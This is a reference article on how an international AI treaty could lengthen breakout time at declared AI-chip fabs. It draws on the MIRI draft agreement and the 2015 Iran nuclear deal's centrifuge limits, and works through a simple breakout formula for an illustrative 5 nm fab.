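# Treaty provisions that lengthen breakout from declared chipmaking capacity

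## Declared fabs and the problem of breakout

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence would have to deal with the factories that make AI chips. The most capable AI systems run on thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for training or running AI models, and few factories in the world can produce them. An agreement could close those factories or, since many of them also make chips for phones and computers, let them run under inspection. Each member state would then report its chip factories, or fabs, to the treaty's inspectors and open them to monitoring. Fabs reported and monitored in this way are called declared fabs.

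A state that has declared its fabs under a treaty can quit the agreement, or break it openly, and still own the buildings and equipment. It can then make AI chips without restriction far sooner than a state that has to build a fab from nothing. Arms-control specialists call this "breakout", a term familiar from uranium enrichment and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Some treaty provisions would slow breakout, for instance by capping a fab's output or by locking its surplus machines under seal. No such treaty is in force, so the limited evidence comes from draft agreements, semiconductor engineering, export controls and older arms control.

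### From design to tested accelerator

To make an accelerator, engineers first design it, laying out tens of billions of transistors and their wiring to suit one particular fab's process. American companies dominate this stage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data release from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, covers the four leading US designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Google relies on help from Broadcom, its long-standing partner, and Amazon's own chip unit relies on help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

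A mask shop then turns the design into photomasks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto the wafer. Each design needs at least one mask for each patterned layer. The big foundries make most of their advanced masks themselves, so the mask shop usually belongs to the same company as the fab.

Wafer processing takes the longest. The fab lays a thin film on a wafer, a blank disc of silicon, coats the film with a light-sensitive layer and loads the wafer into a scanner, the lithography machine that projects the mask's pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, add material and polish the surface flat, and the wafer goes back to the scanner for its next layer. This cycle repeats dozens of times for an advanced chip. For the finest layers, the scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints in one exposure a pattern that older deep ultraviolet (DUV)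 scanners need several exposures to print. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV scanners.

Current accelerators are made on 3 nm to 5 nm process nodes, which are industry labels for chip generations and no longer measure a physical length. Epoch AI puts the share of TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs), at about 90% for advanced nodes. Across all chip generations, TSMC's share of the world foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC of China 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, which reports the same industry ranking. SMIC's revenue grew by a fifth that quarter, but 蘇 attributes the growth to chips for PCs, networking, memory and the parts around AI processors.

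The processor also needs memory that can supply data quickly enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron, the only American maker, 18% (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Samsung may since have taken the lead. Analysts at Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate its third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, compared with $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

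Advanced packaging joins the processor dies to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC dominates this stage too, and its capacity has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. Probes check each die while it is still on the wafer, to avoid wasting scarce HBM on defective processors, and a final test checks the finished package. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States supply most of the test machines.

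Epoch AI estimates that in ordinary commercial production, the processor die is made about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to arrive before packaging starts.

Breakout depends heavily on how much of each production stage already goes to AI. In 2025 the four American designers consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies, by Epoch AI's estimate. The other advanced wafers became chips for phones, PCs and networking equipment. So a fab that has never made an accelerator may well have the tools to make one, while spare HBM and packaging capacity are much harder to find. A state that left an agreement with a large phone-chip fab and no memory supplier could end up with many processors but no HBM to package with them.

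Market shares also combine a company's revenue from plants in different countries, whereas a treaty binds the state where each plant is located. TSMC, for example, makes advanced chips in both Arizona and Taiwan. To work out a rival's breakout time, a government would have to identify the plants on the rival's territory.

### What breakout time measures

In chipmaking, breakout time is the time from a state's decision to stop complying until it holds a stated number of finished, tested AI accelerators outside the agreement's control.

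Breakout time is measured from a state's decision to break out, not from any announcement, because the state can order parts or commission masks while inspectors are still on site. Other governments therefore have only the time that remains after they notice to react.

Breakout time ends when the state has a tested accelerator. Measuring to a working data center would also count the time needed for power, cooling and networking, which a state may already have at the sites where it runs permitted AI. That would credit chip provisions with delays caused by the electricity grid. A processed wafer would be too early an end point because it can't compute anything without memory and packaging.

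The number has to be stated because a few hundred accelerators and a few hundred thousand are very different undertakings. The first depends mostly on how long one batch takes to pass through every stage, the other on how many wafers the fab can push through each month. For scale, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work with a world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and they put the power draw of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022.)

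A declared fab shortens nearly every part of the route to breakout. It already has clean rooms, ultrapure water, a power supply, and tools that technicians have matched to one another. Its staff know the machines and have a working process, which is the hardest thing to buy. The process is a long list of settings, tuned over years, that yields enough good chips per wafer to be worth running.

SK hynix gives some idea of how much that experience matters. In a remark that Jie quotes, the company told investors that its advantages in yield and quality "cannot be replicated in a short period of time", though one would expect a market leader under pressure to say this. Its trouble with HBM4, its newest memory, supports the claim. Despite the company's lead, signal problems delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, according to an industry analysis that 권 relays.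 Meanwhile, the company moved part of the capacity to ordinary server and mobile memory. An existing line can evidently change product without a new building, but this switch was away from HBM, and switching back may be slower.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build unseen. They expect this barrier to last for some years but to weaken as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. For now, a state that wanted to cheat could get unrestricted accelerators fastest from fabs that inspectors already know about.

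### Detection, deterrence and delay

A treaty can aim to detect violations, deter them or slow them down. Most writing on AI agreements concentrates on detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as anything that makes one party more confident that another is keeping the rules, "typically by detecting violations". A camera over a fab's loading dock, for example, can record a truck leaving but can't delay it.

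The prospect of sanctions or an attack on the fab may deter leaders from a violation, but only if they believe it will happen. Delay doesn't depend on what they believe, because even if a government is fully determined and has announced what it is doing, its engineers still have to fetch the scanners from storage, install them and get them printing properly again.

Detection, deterrence and delay depend on one another. Months of delay are wasted if nobody sees the violation begin, and the threat of sanctions deters little if the accelerators will be running before the sanctions hurt. Still, the provisions that lengthen breakout are meant to create delay, and they matter most when a state withdraws openly. Other states then don't have to detect anything, and the only open question is how long they have to respond.

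### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full model treaty that confronts this problem. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty, here called the MIRI draft, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. That limit was slightly below the scale of near-frontier models in August 2025. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, and some AI research would be prohibited. Chip production could continue under monitoring. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set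 policy by consensus. Each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that runs the monitoring and proposes changes to technical rules. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Taiwan, which has the most important fabs, needs a special arrangement. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues cite this precedent and suggest a similar arrangement for fabs.

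The draft would also let the Executive Council limit yearly production of AI chips, so that no member accumulates excess capacity for a rapid exit. The reasoning is that AI chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while the equipment that makes them can keep producing for many. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned that a country could join, build up a chip supply chain under the treaty's protection and then withdraw. The provisions that lengthen breakout from declared fabs start from this concern about excess production capacity.

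They define breakout as ending later than in the definition above, when somebody succeeds in creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Delay at the fab may add little time to breakout in this sense, because a state that leaves the treaty could seize the monitored accelerators already on its territory and start training at once. That delay protects other states only if something also limits the use of those existing chips.

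Scher and colleagues considered going further. If governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss, since they think inspectors can track chips and check their use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier paper by three members of the same group, describes the stricter course of a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. Rival states could verify it easily because they would only have to confirm that no fab was producing cutting-edge chips. Most breakout provisions fall between monitoring fabs that run freely and stopping them altogether. They let the fab keep working but reduce its ability to change course quickly.

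Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones, and the case for using that room rests on this limit. To counter overt violations, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project, all of which take time.

### What eight proposals contain

Few proposals deal with fabs in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared the measures in eight published proposals for AI agreements. Only the MIRI draft and a 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, include caps on chip production. They are also the only two with export controls on fab equipment. Three others, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), Harack and colleagues (2025), and Scher and Thiergart, include fab inspections. The remaining three, by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre,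 and Baker and colleagues, have none of these measures, although the last two provide for tracking chip production.

No proposal in this count combines a production cap with fab inspections, although a treaty would need inspections to verify compliance with a cap. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the MIRI draft does monitor chip plants, from memory and processor production through to assembly. Koopmanschap and Barten credit it with production tracking instead of fab inspections. The three proposals that do include fab inspections are studies of verification, not complete agreements, so their lack of caps is unsurprising.

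More tellingly, the comparison has no category for storing or destroying surplus tools, converting plants or rationing spare parts. Export controls on equipment govern tools that cross a border, not what a state with its own fabs may keep. Barnett and colleagues come somewhat closer, listing the verified shutdown of fabs, which they rate as facing no technological hurdles, and fab inspections, which they think still need significant work.

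Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback for the worst case is to halt production of new AI chips, which they argue is possible because only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and memory makers exist. Their argument is persuasive while the host state cooperates. But once that state has expelled the inspectors, it decides for itself whether the fab runs, and they do not say what other governments should do then.

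## How the 2015 Iran deal lengthened breakout

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the closest precedent for leaving a declared factory open while making it slower to misuse. Iran's factories enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few percent, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. To raise the share of uranium-235, engineers turn uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it at very high speed in centrifuges, which drive the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards the wall. One centrifuge changes the mixture only a little, so operators pipe about 170 of them together into a cascade. The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, which makes arms control difficult.

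### The limits

Iran agreed to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States in July 2015. The UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which reproduces the full text. At the time, Iran had about 18,500 first-generation centrifuges (IR-1s) and another 1,000 of a more powerful type, the IR-2m. Only about 9,900 of the IR-1s were enriching uranium, according to the chapter *Uranium* in a guide to the deal.

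The deal allowed Iran to run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Iran could keep 1,044 more at Fordow, a smaller plant it had begun in secret, but could not enrich uranium with them. That left 6,104 installed machines, and Iran had to remove over 13,000 others. For 15 years, it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.

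Each limit kept Iran from getting around the others. Without the stock limit, Iran could have used its permitted machines to stockpile reactor-grade uranium for years, and reaching that grade takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Without the limit on enrichment level, it could have filled its 300 kg allowance with much more highly enriched uranium. The type of machine mattered as much as the number, because 5,060 IR-2ms would have done more than four times the work of 5,060 IR-1s.

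Iran could keep developing advanced centrifuges, but only on a small scale and without accumulating enriched uranium. In its IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades, it had to weld the outlet pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams mixed again.

### What Iran removed and where it went

Removing a centrifuge adds little to breakout time if its pipes, power supply and mountings stay in place, because a crew can quickly reinstall it. The storage rule therefore also covered the surrounding equipment. At Natanz, Iran had to remove every excess centrifuge, including all the IR-2ms, along with the gas pipework, its valves and pressure sensors, and the frequency inverters that drive the motors at the right speed. It also had to remove the equipment, including the vacuum pumps, from one idle station for withdrawing gas. At Fordow, crews had to empty one wing completely, later removing even the electrical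 cables, control cabinets and the blocks that held the centrifuges.

Nearly all of this went to Hall B at Natanz, a production hall in the same plant as Hall A, where the permitted machines stayed. Crews dismantled the machines quickly, removing 4,112 IR-1s (around 147 a day) and 160 IR-2ms (around six a day) in about four weeks from 18 October 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, confirmed on 16 January 2016 that the excess Natanz equipment was in Hall B (IAEA, 2016, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*). This confirmation triggered the lifting of sanctions. Iran had another year to finish at Fordow, and the agency's head reported that it had met the deadline (Amano, 2017, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran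 Concerning Centrifuge Removal*).

Inspectors kept Hall B under continuous monitoring. The deal let them use electronic seals that transmit their own status and gave them daily access to the relevant buildings on request. They had to verify that stored equipment stayed in place unless Iran needed it for repairs. Iran could remove an IR-1 from storage only to replace another IR-1, one for one, and only after the IAEA had confirmed that the old machine had failed or was damaged. The stored IR-2ms were not needed for repairs, because no production cascade of IR-2ms remained.

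The same rule limited manufacturing. Iran had thousands of IR-1s in storage, which it had to use as spares, and it could make new ones only if that stock fell to 500. Inspectors also numbered and tracked the rotor tubes and bellows that go into every centrifuge, so that Iran could not build more in secret.

Nobody permanently damaged the machines in Hall B, although the negotiators had insisted on such damage in other parts of the program. At Arak, where the reactor could have produced plutonium, Iran filled the openings of the reactor vessel with concrete. In one IR-1 cascade at the Natanz pilot plant, crews removed the rotors and electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes.

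### Calculating twelve months

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Breakout time in years is roughly the number of SWU needed for one bomb's uranium divided by the number the centrifuges can perform in a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates that a bomb with a 16 kg core takes about 4,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium. Production data from Natanz put the average IR-1 centrifuge at 0.79 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would take about 12 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

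A large stock of low-enriched uranium greatly shortens breakout. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.5% has about 28, so most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015) quotes Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call such material "stored enrichment work". The Wisconsin Project calculates that a state with 1,053 kg of it needs only about 955 SWU more for a bomb. Its estimates for different numbers of centrifuges follow.

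| IR-1s in use | Months from natural uranium | Months from a large 3.5% stock |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| 6,104 (permitted to be installed) | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5,060 (permitted to enrich) | 12 | 2.9 |

Cutting the number of centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 would alone have lengthened breakout by little more than a month, and removing the enriched uranium stockpile alone would have added about five months. Doing both adds more than ten months because the effects multiply.

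The 300 kg that Iran could keep is a little over a quarter of what a bomb requires. If this stock saves work in proportion, the 12 months shrink to a little over nine. The US government nevertheless estimated about 12 months with the stock included. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, explains part of the difference. Albright and Burkhard write that simple calculations underestimate breakout time because they assume ideal cascades, and Iran's were far from ideal. Their calculator corrects for this with computer simulations and assumes a bomb needs 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. It gives 2.2 months before the deal, when Iran had over 18,000 IR-1s and 14 tons of low-enriched uranium, and 12.4 months once the deal took effect.

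The Wisconsin Project and Albright and Burkhard both arrive at 12 months partly by coincidence, since their assumptions differ. The Wisconsin Project assumes a smaller bomb, no enriched stock and no reinstalled centrifuges. Albright and Burkhard assume a larger bomb, use of the 300 kg enriched stock, and IR-1 centrifuges reinstalled from storage during the breakout.

Iran had to work constantly to keep its stock at 300 kg. The 5,060 centrifuges would produce about 100 kg a month, a third of the limit, according to Albright's Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015). Iran would have to dilute the surplus, sell it abroad or stop enriching.

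Breakout in this sense ends when Iran has enough gas for one bomb, well before it has a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that building the weapon would take several more months or longer, and says Iran would be unlikely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single bomb. According to the Washington Institute, American officials wanted a breakout time of one year because they thought it was long enough to detect a violation and respond by diplomacy or force.

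### Store or destroy

In Senate testimony before the deal, *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, Albright (2014) argued that the excess centrifuges "should ideally be destroyed" rather than stored, because Iran could reinstall them and return to more than 20,000 SWU a year. The negotiators reportedly hoped to make reinstallation difficult by removing key equipment. Albright's institute had tried to devise such measures, including removing the pipework, and judged that Iran could reverse them with less than six months of diligent work. Nobody had practical experience of disabling a centrifuge plant, and North Korea had undone comparable steps at its plutonium facilities faster than expected.

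As a compromise, Albright proposed destroying a small, carefully chosen set of parts, such as valves and pressure gauges. Iran had imported much of this equipment in breach of export controls or sanctions, so replacing it would presumably have been difficult. Albright also foresaw that Iran might reinstall centrifuges without openly racing to build a bomb. It could accuse the United States of breaking its promises and increase the number of centrifuges in retaliation, which would make a strong response harder to justify.

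The most alarming estimate came from Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in July 2016 that Iran could restore its old enrichment capacity within 45 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, found this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* (2016). The centrifuges were intact at Natanz with their piping, cooling systems and electronics, and Iranian crews had long experience of installing them. But to put back all the centrifuges removed at Natanz, the crews would have had to install about 250 a day for 45 days. They had removed about 150 a day, and installation is more delicate than removal.

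Defenders of the deal made much the same point. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts critic Alan Kuperman's argument that Iran would obviously use its stored centrifuges in a breakout. But crews would have to install, balance and spin up thousands of them, and hurried work tends to wreck centrifuges. The US administration's one-year estimate relied partly on that delay. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz also stressed that the stored equipment remained under IAEA monitoring (Moniz, 2017, *Secretary Moniz Statement on Anniversary of JCPOA Implementation Day*).

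The effect of the stored centrifuges on breakout time depends on their type. Albright and Burkhard assume that Iran could reinstall two cascades of IR-1s, or about 340 machines, a month. At that rate, Iran would need about two and a half years to reinstall all the IR-1s removed from Natanz, and the 12.4-month estimate already includes those it could reinstall in time. If Iran also reinstalled all 1,000 IR-2ms within the first three months, breakout time would fall to seven or eight months. Albright and Burkhard write that senior American officials, and later French ones, privately acknowledged that the one-year figure did not count reinstalled IR-2ms.

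The critics had the better argument about the IR-2m centrifuges. These centrifuges made up less than a tenth of the machines removed, and destroying them would have protected four or five months of breakout time. That assumes Iran had no others, and inspectors never established how many it had made.

### After the United States withdrew

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them one at a time. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) describes the breaches as carefully calibrated to create leverage. Albright had predicted similar retaliation.

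Iran first broke the limits that it could exceed without reinstalling anything. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had passed 300 kg, and a week later that Iran was enriching to 4.5%. Iran then began to reinstall stored equipment, including a cascade of IR-2ms that it redeployed at the Natanz pilot plant early in this series of breaches. By November it was also enriching with 30 IR-6s, a newer design, and had started to install a cascade of 164 (Stricker, 2019, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*).

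By late February 2020, Albright and Burkhard put breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. Their estimate assumes that Iran brings all its IR-2m centrifuges back into use, so it should be compared with the seven or eight months they calculate for the start of the deal on the same assumption. Breakout time fell mainly because Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown to about 1,510 kg. Enough of it was at or near 4.5% that Iran might no longer need to start from natural uranium. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2020) found in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that the stock was ten times the limit six months later.

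The IR-2ms took longer to return in full, more than two years, compared with the three months that Albright and Burkhard allow for a breakout. By February 2022, 1,024 were running, about as many as Iran had put into storage, according to JINSA (2022), a Washington policy institute critical of the deal. This pace is weak evidence of how fast Iran could have worked, since it was applying pressure and had reason to go gradually.

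While the monitoring lasted, inspectors could report each step but could not prevent it. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's additional inspection measures, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA cameras installed under the deal. After that, inspectors could no longer keep count of the centrifuges and rotors Iran was making.

In April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 60%. About 40 kg at that level is roughly enough for one nuclear explosive, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). A year later, the institute put breakout time at zero (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*). Its *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) estimates that Iran could by then have made its first 25 kg of weapon-grade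 uranium in about a week, using just four advanced cascades. Inspectors might not have noticed in time if Iran had delayed their access.

Governments argued again over storing centrifuges when they tried to revive the deal. American officials had concluded in 2021 that they could not restore the 12-month breakout time, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Iran now had far more advanced centrifuges, and Albright's institute estimated that breakout time would be only five to six months if Iran mothballed them instead of destroying them, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*.

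In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Before the attack, Iran held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, 274.5 kg enriched to 20% and 5,508.8 kg enriched to 5%. Iran Watch, which tracks the program, thinks this stock may be temporarily out of Iran's reach, though Israel's prime minister said the strikes had not destroyed it. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a mechanism in Resolution 2231 to restore UN sanctions. The debate has since turned to how Iran might rebuild. *Iran's Nuclear Reconstitution Options* (Nephew, 2025) says that Iran took most of twenty years to build the program and may choose a different design this time.

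Even complete removal might now gain less time than storage did in 2015. *Coming Up Short*, a newsletter by strategicsimplicity, estimates that Iran would need only six or seven months to break out even with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium. That is about two months longer than under limits like those of 2015. The estimate assumes that Iran has enough machines on hand to install quickly, which is doubtful after the strikes. But Iranian engineers have learned to build and install much better centrifuges, and they would keep that knowledge even if the old ones were destroyed.

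### What carries over to chip tools

The Security Council declared that the deal should set no precedent for other states, but its technical limits still offer lessons for a chip treaty. A limit on capacity works much better together with a limit on stocks. Finished processor dies and high-bandwidth memory resemble low-enriched uranium in that most of the slow production work is already done. The IR-2m centrifuges suggest that a treaty should deal first with the few most productive tools, even if it lets a state store the rest. Fab inspectors could follow the deal's rule on spares by confirming that a tool has failed before a stored one replaces it. Anyone publishing a breakout estimate should state which stored tools they expect the state to bring back into use.

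Breakout time is harder to calculate for chipmaking than for uranium enrichment. Centrifuges of one type are interchangeable, and each additional cascade adds to a plant's output. A fab needs many different tools in a fixed sequence, so losing one type can stop a whole line, and no single unit measures its remaining capacity the way the SWU measures enrichment capacity. There is also no natural threshold for accelerators equivalent to the amount of enriched uranium needed for one bomb.

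The two cases differ even more in how easily a state could replace destroyed equipment. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so destroying them would have delayed it only until it built more. A state that lost its EUV scanners would have to buy new ones from ASML or develop its own, so the case for destroying them is stronger than it was for Iran's IR-1 centrifuges.

A production limit would also cost more for chips than it did for uranium. Russia had a contract to fuel Iran's only power reactor, so Iran had little civilian use for the uranium it gave up. Fabs also supply phone and computer makers, so their owners would have a strong commercial reason to keep every tool running.

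## Calculating breakout time for a declared fab

Chipmaking has no unit like the SWU, but breakout time can be roughly calculated for one fab that makes one kind of accelerator. This reference uses its own simple model, and most of the inputs come from commercial production, where companies care about cost as well as speed. The model shows which delays matter most and how much that depends on the number of accelerators the state wants, but it can't predict how long a real state would take.

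### The formula

**Breakout time = preparation + cycle time + packaging and test + (accelerators wanted − stock held) ÷ monthly output**

Preparation consists of restoring tools, making photomasks and adjusting the process before the first AI wafer enters the fab. Cycle time is the time one wafer takes to pass through the fab. Packaging and test covers the steps from a finished wafer to a working accelerator. The final term, the time between the first finished accelerator and the last, is needed because a fab delivers its output gradually.

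Stock held means the accelerators the state can use at once, including monitored ones it could seize. If this stock already meets the target, breakout takes no time. The examples below set the stock to zero to isolate what the fab contributes.

When tasks run in parallel, the longest one determines how long preparation takes. If engineers need 20 weeks to restore a fab's scanners while a mask shop needs eight weeks to make the photomasks, preparation takes 20 weeks. A treaty rule that added eight weeks to the scanner work would delay breakout by eight weeks. Adding the same eight weeks to the mask work would cause no delay, because the masks would still be ready before the scanners. In project planning, the critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the total time. A treaty provision lengthens breakout only if it delays a task on the critical path, or delays another task enough to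 put it on the critical path.

Monthly output works in a similar way. It can't exceed the smallest of three supplies: good processor dies, high-bandwidth memory and packaging capacity.

### The reference fab

The illustrative fab starts 20,000 wafers a month on a 5 nm process. TSMC originally planned the same capacity and process for Arizona, according to the chip-design software company Cadence. Many advanced fabs are larger. TSMC later raised the Arizona plan to 50,000 wafers a month, 30,000 of them at 3 nm, as the research firm SemiAnalysis reported. TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan can process more than a million wafers a year, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*.

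For a real fab, even the number of wafer starts may be uncertain. The OECD's *The chip landscape* says that commercial databases disagree about which nodes a fab runs and tend to overstate capacity at the smallest one. It also says that China probably has more capacity than the databases show. Inspectors who could count wafers at a declared fab would have a much more accurate figure.

Suppose the fab makes a processor the size of the one in Nvidia's H100, about 814 square millimetres. A standard wafer is 300 mm across, and Epoch AI allows for a 3 mm loss at the edge, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 mm. With diameter d and die area A, a common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

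πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A) = 83 − 23 = 60

The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the subtraction removes the dies that the round edge cuts off.

Some of the 60 dies on each wafer will have defects. Epoch AI models a yield between 40% and 70%, with 60% most likely, for the two dies in Nvidia's B200, which are about 800 square millimetres each. At 60%, a wafer gives 36 good dies. A long-established line may do better. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* assumes 0.05 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 5 nm family and calculates 47 perfect and 21 defective dies per wafer for a large graphics processor, a yield of 69%. Some of the defective dies are still usable.

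At 36 good dies per wafer, the reference fab can make 720,000 processors a month. A hundred thousand accelerators need about 2,800 wafers, or four days of wafer starts. A million need about 28,000 wafers, or six weeks. Packaging losses have little effect, since Epoch AI puts yields for the mature version of TSMC's process at 95% to 99%. The choice of chip matters more, because an accelerator with two dies of this size, like the B200, would double the wafers and time needed.

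### Cycle time and packaging

Cycle time for an average chip is about 12 weeks, but advanced processes can take 14 to 20, according to Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, an article for the US chip industry's trade association. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* gives a cycle time of about three months for TSMC's 5 nm process and much longer for its 3 nm process. The reference fab has a cycle time of 14 weeks, near the short end of both estimates.

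TSMC's 5 nm process uses 81 masks, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*, so 14 weeks allows a little over a day for each masked layer. Wafers in a fab spend most of their time waiting, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, so a 14-week cycle contains less than seven weeks of processing. A state could shorten the cycle toward that figure by moving its AI wafers to the front of every queue.

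Epoch AI allows one to four weeks to test a finished wafer and cut it into dies, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final test. It assumes 10 weeks overall from finished wafer to shipped accelerator, and the reference fab uses the same figure. Yinug allows six weeks, but that figure is for chips in general, most of which don't need HBM mounted beside them.

With no preparation, 100,000 accelerators would therefore take about 25 weeks: 14 weeks in the fab, 10 weeks in packaging and test, and four days of output. A million would take about 30 weeks, only five more, because nearly all of the time is spent producing the first accelerator.

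A determined state could fill a small order faster. If it halved the cycle time to seven weeks and cut packaging and testing to seven weeks, the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, it would have 100,000 accelerators in about 15 weeks. Matching that speed for a million would be much harder, because the 28,000 wafers needed would fill the fab for six weeks and the queues would return.

Breakout time is much shorter if the fab is already making AI chips under monitoring. With 20,000 wafer starts a month and a 14-week cycle, the fab holds about 65,000 part-finished wafers at any moment, enough for more than two million accelerators. Because the oldest of these are nearly finished, a state that seized the fab would skip the cycle time and have 100,000 accelerators in about 11 weeks. A fab making phone chips would not give the state this head start, because its part-finished wafers would carry the wrong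 design.

### Preparation and yield

Preparation is the least certain term because it depends on how the treaty has changed the fab. A fab that already makes the right chip needs no preparation, but one that makes phone chips on the same node needs new photomasks and has to adjust its process somewhat. Yinug estimates that a manufacturer takes around 24 weeks to perfect the process for a chip and raise its yield and volume.

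A company waits for good yields because it has to sell its chips at a profit. A state in a hurry can start at once and throw away the bad dies. How much that costs depends on the density of defects. In Murphy's model, the one Tom's Hardware uses, yield depends on the die's area A and the number of defects per unit area D:

yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD)²

For an 814-square-millimetre die, a defect density of 0.05 per square centimetre gives a yield of about 68%. At ten times that density, the yield falls to 6%, or between three and four good dies per wafer. Even at the lower yield, the reference fab could make processors for 100,000 accelerators from six weeks of wafer starts, so waiting 24 weeks for a better process would make no sense. A million accelerators would need 14 months of wafer starts at that yield, so the wait would be worthwhile.

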